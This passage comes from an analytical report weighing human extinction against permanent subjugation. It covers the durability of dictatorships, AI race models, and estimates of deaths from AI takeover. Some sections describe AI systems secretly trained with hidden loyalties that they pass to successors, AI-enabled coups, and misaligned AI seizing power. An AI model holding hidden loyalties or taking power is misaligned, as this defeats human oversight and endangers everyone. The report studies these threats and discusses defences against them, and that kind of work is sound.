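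The calculation is the same as the earlier one about recovery from tyranny, except that the share of healthy time replaces the chance of freedom. A person who would accept a mixture of healthy time and time in the bad state only if at least half of it was healthy treats a year in the bad state as being as bad as a healthy year is good. In the resulting British ratings, about a third of the 243 states were rated worse than death.

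Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, compared these ratings with the lives of people who were in such states. They surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over, and 115 of the 6,611 who gave usable answers were in a state that the British ratings put below death. About 45 per cent of the 115 said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied with their lives.

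The researchers did not ask the 115 people whether they would rather be dead. Some of those who suffered most may already have died or been too ill to reply, and elderly Swedes may see things differently from the British public. But the healthy people who made the ratings probably underestimated how well others cope with illness.

The number of health states that people rate as worse than death also depends on how researchers ask. Bernfort and colleagues mention a newer set of ratings, made with a different method and a more detailed questionnaire, in which fewer than 5 per cent of the states are rated worse than death. In *Does context matter?*, the British figure rose from 12 to 25 per cent when people imagined having only three months to live and limited support.

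People also differ in whether they would ever choose death over poor health. In a small study, *A new method for valuing health*, 18 of 76 people never preferred immediate death to any of the health states they were shown. Fourteen of those 18 couldn't think of any health problem so bad that they would rather die immediately than live with it for ten years.

Free people who imagine life under a tyrant may make the same mistake as healthy people who imagine being ill, thinking of everything they would lose and forgetting what would be left. That would fit the evidence from slavery, where many people found reasons to live in conditions that outsiders thought worse than death. But unlike an illness, a ruler with the personalised propaganda that Amodei fears could make people say they were happy, or even make them happy. Their answers would then be poor evidence that subjugation was bearable.

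### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which people choose between human extinction and permanent dictatorship. Gallup's 1961 questions did not mention extinction. In a 2018 talk, *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert set aside catastrophes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential, a category that would include lasting subjugation. Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports answers from people on Twitter and Tumblr to questions about suffering and oblivion, but they were volunteers from the blogger's own online circles.

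The closest experiment took place in Ukraine during the war with Russia. For *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) surveyed 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Each person used a tablet to compare four pairs of war strategies in private. The strategies differed in how many Ukrainians would die, how much territory Ukraine would give up, how likely Russia was to launch a nuclear strike, and who would govern in Kyiv afterwards.

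When people could choose to avoid a Russian-controlled government, 76 per cent did. In a second version with much greater harms and risks, including up to 160,000 military deaths in a year and up to a 45 per cent risk of a nuclear strike, the figure was 77 per cent. It had been 79 per cent in 2022. Opposition to giving up territory had weakened more since then.

The researchers describe this as resistance "at any cost", which goes further than their evidence. About a quarter of respondents did not reject Russian control, and no strategy carried a risk above 45 per cent. People seem to express more resolve when the question is blunter. Ukrainska Pravda's *89% of Ukrainians ready to fight back* (2023) reports a November 2022 poll in which 89 per cent wanted to keep resisting even if Russia used tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield or against a city. That poll did not ask people to choose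 between two strategies, so the figures are not directly comparable.

A nuclear strike on Ukraine would also leave most Ukrainians alive. The people in the experiment cared about deaths and nuclear risk when both strategies led to the same political result, but when the results differed, they mostly put self-government first. Someone with those priorities might accept a considerable risk of extinction to stay free, but would have no reason to prefer certain extinction, because an extinct nation does not govern itself either.

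## How bad, and how lasting, could subjugation through AI be?

Soviet rule ended, but some people who study AI think a future tyranny might be permanent, because a ruler with advanced AI could remove the weaknesses that brought down earlier ones. They call this lock-in, meaning a political order becomes so secure that nobody can change it for a very long time.

### Why tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of life, were short-lived by nature or by accident. In an extract on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years before foreign armies destroyed it, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan thinks a regime that avoids military defeat will last if it can manage succession, which is difficult because future leaders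 learn about freer countries and lose faith in their own. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Khrushchev, who dismantled much of Stalin's system.

North Korea does not fit this theory well. The Kim family has passed on power twice since 1948, next door to a much richer and freer South Korea. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and still did not liberalise the country when he inherited it. So a dynasty can survive both succession and comparison with a more successful neighbour without AI.

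80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a longer article on the same subject, names resistance at home as a cause of collapse, in addition to foreign defeat and succession. AI could affect all three.

### How AI could remove the weaknesses

Surveillance used to take a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people, partly because letters had to be steamed open and tapes listened to by hand. AI systems could read and listen to everything at once for a small number of rulers. 80,000 Hours also worries that better lie detectors would let a regime find and remove officials who do not truly believe in it.

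Watching people is not enough to control them, though. On 9 October 1989 the Stasi knew that a large demonstration was coming in Leipzig, and the government had thousands of armed men in the city. About 70,000 people marched anyway, the local commanders decided not to use force, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

A ruler with autonomous weapons would not depend on such commanders. If machines also ran the factories, the tax office and the power stations, he would depend less on everyone else, because a general strike only works against a ruler who needs the strikers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores how AI that matches human abilities could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Carvalho considers this extreme outcome unlikely, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

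AI might also solve the problem of succession, since a ruler could leave his army and police under the control of an AI system that pursues his goals after his death. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by AI could preserve almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Digital information can last this long because computers can compare copies and correct errors. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its instructions and, at each point, follows the version that at least two of them share. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that the system goes wrong there is about three in a trillion.

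Even perfectly copied instructions can be ambiguous. "Protect the revolution" could mean almost anything after five hundred years. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing whole minds that understood the original goals, so that later systems could consult them. They argue only that lock-in would be technically possible, and they assume an institution strong enough to defend itself against everyone else.

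That assumption matters because outsiders have often ended the worst regimes. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in less than four years, and stopped because Vietnam invaded. Under a world government, no outside state would exist to intervene, as Hook and Jaspers both saw. It is doubtful that a lead in AI could give one state that much power, and without such dominance, even a regime with perfectly obedient machines could lose a war.

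### Whom would the machines obey?

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this safeguard even in established democracies.

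The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him, and those systems could pass on the hidden loyalty when they help build their successors. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

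The paper recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These measures would have to be in place before anyone attempted a coup. Replacing soldiers with machines does not have to make coups easier, because a machine trained to refuse illegal orders might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript.

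People who use AI to seize power also risk losing it to the AI. In an online discussion of the report, one participant pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems, because they would no longer have enough loyal humans to keep the systems under control. They would also understand these systems less well than the generals they had replaced, and a misaligned AI could take power for itself.

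### The arithmetic of duration

Suppose a regime has the same chance, *h*, of ending each year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and on average it lasts 1/*h* years. If *h* is 2 per cent, it has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If *h* is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), tracked 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They counted a regime as continuing if a new leader came from the same ruling group. About 13 per cent of military regimes ended each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies, the most durable type. The table compares these rates with two much lower ones.

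| Yearly chance of ending | Average length | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 8 years | Less than 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies) | 50 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Regimes born in violent social revolutions have also lasted unusually long. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, covers all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) gives the study's average lifespans as nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 for the rest. The first figure probably understates how long revolutionary regimes eventually last, because several, including China's and Cuba's, are still in power. In related work, some of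 the same researchers found that 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years. That is equivalent to about a 1.1 per cent chance of ending each year, which would give a regime roughly a one-in-three chance of lasting a century. None has yet lasted that long, though Mexico's came closest, at 85 years.

The end of a regime does not necessarily free its subjects. Geddes and her co-authors found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that collapsed were followed by another autocracy, as when Iran's clerics replaced the Shah. Dictatorships appear to last about twice as long when measured until the country becomes democratic, rather than until the regime falls.

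### Could AI lower the yearly chance that far?

The revolutionary regimes offer a rough test of how much AI could prolong a dictatorship. Their early wars tended to leave the survivors with a united leadership, loyal security forces and no organised rivals, much the same advantages that AI is supposed to give a dictator. These regimes broke down at about a fifth of the rate of other dictatorships. To lower the rate from 2 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent, AI would have to make regimes that were already among the most durable break down a twentieth as often.

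Removing one or two causes of collapse would not be enough. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year: 0.8 percentage points from plots within the ruling circle, 0.5 from popular revolt, 0.4 from foreign attack and 0.3 from everything else, including economic collapse and rulers who decide to relax their control. These figures are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion. If AI abolished plots and revolts completely, the yearly risk would fall to 0.7 per cent, and the regime would have an even chance of lasting a century. If AI abolished foreign attack too, the chance would be 74 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, it would also have to eliminate two-thirds of the remaining risk.

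The futurist Anders Sandberg estimated from records of political leaders that dictators who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer on average, on top of roughly twelve. Most dictators lose power to the ambitious people around them before old age can remove them. In a podcast, 80,000 Hours told Sandberg that Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged. Sandberg disagreed. Stalin had been dead for 65 years at the time of the podcast, so Caplan's figure implies a yearly chance of losing power of only about 0.3 per cent.

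Sandberg's estimate is reassuring about medicine but less so about AI, which could replace the ambitious people as well. The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup. Better medicine may explain this, or dictators may have become better at holding on to power.

AI could also create new ways for a regime to fall. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), points out that technology has given encrypted messaging to rebels as well as surveillance to governments. The regime's AI might also malfunction or take over. If it had a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler each year, he would have at most a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, however secure he was against humans. His overthrow would be little comfort to his subjects, because the AI would then rule them.

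Even if most AI-assisted dictatorships were short-lived, a few could last much longer. Suppose nine out of ten had a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, and the tenth had a 0.1 per cent chance. About 21 per cent of all these dictatorships would last a century, and more than two-fifths of those would come from the more durable tenth. Nearly 4 per cent would last a thousand years, and practically all of those would come from the durable tenth. The short lives of past dictatorships therefore do not rule out an occasional regime that makes no fatal mistakes, and one such regime could subjugate everyone if it ruled the world.

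Estimates of the overall danger are low but not negligible. In an extract from his 2008 essay on Econlib, Caplan put at 5 per cent the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century at about 0.3 per cent by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology will allow a ruler to entrench himself permanently, a 25 per cent chance that someone will try, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed.

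These estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5 per cent is equivalent to about 0.5 per cent for each of the ten centuries. Both depend on guesses about things that have never happened. If an attempt had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding instead of 5 per cent, 80,000 Hours' estimate would rise to 3 per cent. 80,000 Hours kept the chance of success low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so its estimate would be too low if people took it as a reason not to resist.

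AI makes a century-long dictatorship much more plausible than we would think from history alone. A dictatorship could last thousands of years only if it had obedient machines, fixed goals and no serious rivals, and kept all three through changes nobody can foresee.

### Would people survive an AI takeover?

An AI that took power for itself would not need human soldiers or officials, and it might not need human subjects either. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction.

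Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. AI systems that expanded their factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, killing people as a side effect. He gave this a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. He added about 5 per cent for killings during the takeover to stop people fighting back, and 4 per cent for an AI that actively wanted people dead. If humanity survived, he thought about 35 per cent of people would still die.

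Greenblatt's figures are no higher because such an AI would need to give up very little to keep people alive. Moving everyone into shelters might delay its expansion by less than a month, losing it less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Greenblatt thought there was an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little about them or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward it for doing so. He then allowed a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because many AI systems were racing each other and none could risk the delay.

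One critic replied that caring slightly about something does not mean devoting a small share of one's resources to it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all his money on peaches, not 1 per cent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that valued humanity a little might always find something it would rather do with the Earth. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, which people often show. He thought that even people who try to maximise the total good would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Other critics saw no reason why an AI should share this restraint. Training on human writing might produce it, but nobody has shown that it would survive in a system far more capable than today's.

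The critics also disagreed with Greenblatt about violence during the takeover. He had observed that most human coups kill few people. They argued that coup leaders usually want a country to rule, and massacres would make it harder to govern and to trade, whereas an AI might not want people to rule or trade with. Greenblatt replied that a patient AI could gain power gradually, and that killing large numbers of people too early would provoke a response that endangered the AI. He later raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill most people from 25 to about 35 per cent.

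Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expects a much deadlier outcome. He told Greenblatt that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably become distorted, so that existing people would not be what it most wanted to keep. But Soares thought he and Greenblatt agreed on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best reduce humanity to "something like zoo animals".

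Greenblatt called his notes "low-effort", and the exact percentages deserve little weight. He also wrote that people should probably act much the same now whether extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 per cent likely. But the likelihood matters to anyone who sees submitting to an AI as the safe alternative to extinction, because on his figures submission would still carry a one-in-four chance of extinction.

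### How would the survivors live?

Short of murder, the least friendly thing an AI might do is ignore people's welfare, as road builders ignore the welfare of insects in a field. Soares thinks something like this is likely and would kill everyone. But if an AI expanded slowly or went elsewhere, some people might survive on whatever it left them.

Keeping people captive would take the AI some effort. Greenblatt thought that an AI that cared slightly about people might keep them in shelters while it destroyed the natural world outside, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers. He counted a scan as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection. Soares's zoo is also captivity, but he offered it as the best that people could hope for from a rogue superintelligence and did not think it likely.

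People might also live in comfortable dependence. According to Greenblatt, after a few decades a patient AI would lose practically nothing by giving humanity an entire star. An AI that respected what people wanted could provide them with health, leisure and good company, but they would have no way to remove it. This would still be subjugation, though many of the subjects might be happier than most people are today. Greenblatt did not estimate how likely this outcome was.

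Hardly anyone in this debate thinks an AI is likely to be deliberately cruel. Greenblatt thought active motives to kill people were "pretty unlikely". He also mentioned, but only as a possibility, that an AI might carry out a threat against someone else by harming people in ways worse than death.

There is more reason to fear cruelty from a human ruler with AI. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths to brutal governments in the twentieth century, and argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with mechanical servants would have less use for this kind of terror. But if he hated a particular group or simply enjoyed cruelty, there might be nobody left to restrain him.

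### Which of these would be worse than extinction?

Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction, because both destroy almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. If people could recover once a regime ended, he would call it a dark age, however miserable it was. Since extinction also destroys those chances, subjugation would be worse than extinction only if subjugated lives were worse than no life at all.

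Comfortable dependence would therefore be better than extinction, even for someone who found it humiliating, as long as people's lives were worth living. The same is true of neglect for those who survived it in tolerable conditions. Captivity is harder to judge, but evidence from slavery and illness suggests that outsiders tend to underestimate what people can find worth living for. Endless torture is still the clearest case in which extinction would be better.

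Even a very long tyranny may not make extinction the better choice. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, roughly the lifetime of a typical mammal species. A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year would take up about a thousand of those years on average. If freedom followed and the population stayed the same, extinction would be better only if a year under the regime were almost a thousand times as bad as a year of freedom is good. The regime would take up most of the future only if its yearly chance of ending fell to around one in a million.

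This calculation depends on counting future generations. Someone with fifty years left to live would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing the fall of a regime that has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, so for them it is practically permanent. The calculation also assumes that the victims are human. 80,000 Hours points out that if computer simulations of people could suffer, a regime could keep resetting them to a time before any rebellion. It might then create far more suffering than any human population could experience, so even a shorter tyranny could be worse than extinction.

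Someone might still accept a risk of extinction to prevent the very worst regimes. Suppose they think life under such a regime would be as bad as freedom is good, and that accepting the risk would remove the danger entirely. If the chance of such a regime this century is 0.3 per cent, they should accept at most about a 0.6 per cent risk of extinction. With Caplan's 5 per cent the limit would be 10 per cent, though his estimate covers a thousand years. Hubinger's estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone was above 10 per cent for the next decade alone.

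## How does fear of subjugation lead states to risk extinction?

Leaders may risk extinction even if they think it far worse than subjugation, if defeat seems likely enough or the other side seems bound to take the same risk anyway. Researchers have built several mathematical models of an AI race to find out when a government would take that risk. Two of these models, whose latest versions date from May 2026, lead to nearly opposite conclusions.

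### Ten per cent against ninety-nine

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical in which military leaders decide whether to give their weapons more autonomy. They estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of armed superhuman AI systems if they do, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. People at war often believe that their survival is at stake, so rational leaders might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction.

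Suppose defeat has a value of 0, victory 1 and extinction −*x*. If racing has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings victory, its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1*x*. Holding back leaves a 1 per cent chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.01. Racing is better whenever *x* is below 8.9. The leaders could therefore think that extinction is almost nine times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, and still choose to race. This is equivalent to valuing life after defeat at almost 0.9 on the scale used earlier, where extinction is 0 and freedom is 1.

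The pressure to race comes mostly from the assumed 99 per cent chance of defeat for a state that holds back. If that chance were 50 per cent, racing would be better only if *x* were below 4. At 20 per cent, *x* would have to be below 1. At 10 per cent, only leaders who preferred extinction to defeat would race. Hendrycks and colleagues invented their figures to make a point, and by Bessent's own figures for computing power, the United States is nowhere near a 99 per cent chance of losing to China.

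The calculation also overstates the case for racing because it treats victory as certain if everyone survives. Hendrycks and colleagues expect every side to improve its weapons, leaving everyone in more danger and nobody with much of an advantage. If two rivals each ran an independent 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 per cent. They compare the arms race to climate change, where each polluter may act sensibly in its own interest but the combined effect is still ruinous.

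Hendrycks returned to the subject in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They warned that the reasoning behind "better dead than red" could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

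### Enmity

The idea that hostility makes a race more dangerous predates the present rivalry with China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents hostility as a number called enmity. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus precautions, builds its AI first. The more precautions the winner has taken, the more likely its AI is to work as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

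A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, the highest value in the model, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If a rival's success means subjugation and a disaster means extinction, a team's enmity is 1 minus the value it places on life under subjugation on the earlier scale. A team with an enmity of 0.1 values that life at 0.9. A team with an enmity above 1 would prefer extinction to subjugation. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their model, so no team in the model prefers extinction.

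In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that drops a few precautions gains a slightly better chance of winning, but makes its AI more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, an enmity of *e*, and abilities spread between 0 and *µ*, the gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety. If *µ* is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 settle at a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is also one half. If their enmity is 0.5, they take every precaution.

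The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, calculated from their formulas with *µ* set to 1. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest.

| Enmity | Value of a rival's success | Two teams, abilities unknown | Two teams, abilities known | Five teams, abilities unknown | Five teams, abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
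| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know everyone's ability, because a team that knows it is just behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up, and the leader then has to cut corners too. Even if two teams each think the other's victory would be 90 per cent as good as their own, they run a 10 per cent risk of disaster when each knows how close the other is.

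When abilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 is only 20 per cent safe, but with a lead of 1 it would be fully safe. This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it for safety. But a government has to want to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The dialogue with China that Bessent described in November is a small sign of such concern.

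Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a simpler model in which these remedies would have no effect unless they ended the rivalry altogether. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. Every state in the model cuts safety to the minimum. The paper explains this by saying that domination is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one, but the security formula has no term for catastrophe, so even certain extinction would not make a state more cautious.

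### A catastrophe that does not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even leaders who did take account of extinction would not slow down if the danger were great.

His reasoning is easiest to see with the leaders who face a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Suppose that if they hold back, their rival will build the same AI with the same 10 per cent risk. Holding back then no longer avoids the danger and is worth 0.009 − 0.1*x*, while racing is still worth 0.9 − 0.1*x*. Racing is better by about 0.89, however large *x* is.

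In a model by Tan, a finance researcher, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, which he describes as far surpassing humans (superintelligence, in this report's terms). The first state to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and that state gains *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe occurs and each state loses *D*. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and a state prefers to go first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

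A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would deploy only if *πV* were greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the cases between this threshold and the lower one for a race the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. Suppose the AI costs $1 trillion to build and is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state $100 trillion. A state with no rival would wait until the AI was worth about $12 trillion, while a state in a race would deploy at about $1.1 trillion. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the threshold without a rival would rise to $112 trillion, but the threshold in a race would not change.

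Tan represents the fear of subjugation by setting the loser's share of the prize near zero, because he expects the winner to dominate its rival in every field. With the figures above, a treaty would have to guarantee the loser about 48 per cent of the prize to close the suicide region. He also suggests requiring any state that wants to deploy to post a large bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, points out that such remedies need an enforcer, and that no authority stands above the great powers. He instead proposes a voluntary broker that would help AI laboratories share resources and would spend its fees on alignment research.

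A state may also want to win because it thinks its rival is careless. If it believes its own AI would be 90 per cent safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, then going first instead of its rival reduces the expected loss by $10 trillion. That is more than the cost of building the AI, so the state would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it doesn't depend on fear of subjugation. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who reasoned in a similar way.

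The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race by itself. Such a disaster might persuade each side that the danger is greater than it had thought, and that winning the race is therefore even more important.

### Why nuclear weapons are different

Nuclear deterrence depends on the prospect of a large catastrophe making leaders more cautious. Tan explains the difference by applying his formula to a nuclear first strike, with *π* now the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A state that does not strike survives, because the other side has no reason to strike either. Waiting therefore has a payoff of zero, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the formula.

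The value of victory needed to justify a first strike is then (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, the same threshold at which a state with no rival would deploy its AI. With the earlier figures, this is again about $12 trillion, rising to $112 trillion if the catastrophe is ten times as costly. If the enemy has submarines and the first strike has only a 10 per cent chance of success, victory would have to be worth $910 trillion even with the smaller catastrophe.

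The formulas differ only in what happens to a state that waits. It survives in the nuclear case, but in the AI race its fate depends on what its rival builds.

That contrast is too sharp, because whether waiting is safe depends on what a state expects its rival to do. A nuclear power that expects an attack, like the Soviet leaders in an earlier example, is not safe if it waits, so its position is much like that of a state in Tan's AI race. If a state in an AI race expects its rival to wait, it is much like a nuclear power in a stable standoff.

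### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for that second possibility. It concludes that a purely self-interested state would join a moratorium on developing superintelligence if losing control of it would be harmful enough. Two of the seven researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

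In their model, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win. A safe victory is worth 1, and both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. If one breaks the moratorium, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but it risks a catastrophe. With the researchers' main figures, breaking the moratorium is a mistake if *C* is greater than about 1.6.

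The decision is harder for a state whose rival is already racing. Pausing would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, and would cut the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent. It is worth doing only if *C* is greater than 8.9. (The figure happens to match the one in the first calculation, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic "worlds", distinguished by which choices are stable. The table gives each world's boundaries in their equations, for evenly matched states and for a case where one state has a clear lead (0.2 on their scale).

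| World | Stable outcome | *C* if the states are even | *C* if one state leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Preemption, each side fears its rival's victory more than it fears the catastrophe. In Trust, both sides would rather pause together than race each other, but neither wants to pause alone. In Subversion, the leader can be careful, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, racing is so dangerous that neither side is tempted.

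These results depend on how bad each state thinks defeat would be. Suppose defeat means subjugation and the states are evenly matched. Someone who values life under subjugation at 0.9 has a *C* of 9 and would pause even if the rival were racing. Someone who values it at 0.5 has a *C* of 1 and would race even if the rival had paused. To keep a moratorium, a state must value it above about 0.6. So a state can be in Preemption even if it thinks life under its rival would be much better than extinction.

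Other changes make a moratorium easier to sustain. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the prize, evenly matched states would comply at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage.

The 15 per cent risk is a rough figure that Roussel and colleagues chose because the typical expert forecast of extinction is around 5 per cent, while forecasts for a wider range of disasters, including permanent loss of control, are higher. If the risk were 5 per cent, *C* would have to be above 2.9 for evenly matched states to keep a moratorium. This comparison is unreliable, though, because the model uses one number for both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains.

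Roussel and colleagues cite American polls to argue that the world is moving towards a moratorium. In one, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In others, about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause, 61 per cent thought AI threatened humanity, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that it would cause human extinction.

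None of these polls asked about losing to China. People can worry about extinction and still want to race, as the leaders with a 99 per cent chance of defeat do, and the model's outcome depends on how the two dangers compare. Single polls also cannot show a trend, and nobody has polled the Chinese public in the same way. Roussel and colleagues also mention government action, including President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

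### Why the two models disagree

The two models seem to contradict each other, because a larger catastrophe has no effect on the race in one but can stop it in the other. Much of the conflict disappears if we include the outcome where neither state deploys in Tan's calculations.

An AI worth $5 trillion is in the suicide region. With the smaller catastrophe, a state expects to lose $6.5 trillion if it deploys first and $10 trillion if it comes second. If neither state deploys, neither loses anything. A state should therefore deploy first if it expects its rival to deploy, since this reduces its expected loss by $3.5 trillion, but wait if it expects its rival to wait, since it would then avoid the $6.5 trillion loss.

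Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Both sides would rather cooperate, but if one defects, the other does better to defect as well. They think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. On these figures, the suicide region is a Trust world in which neither side expects the other to cooperate.

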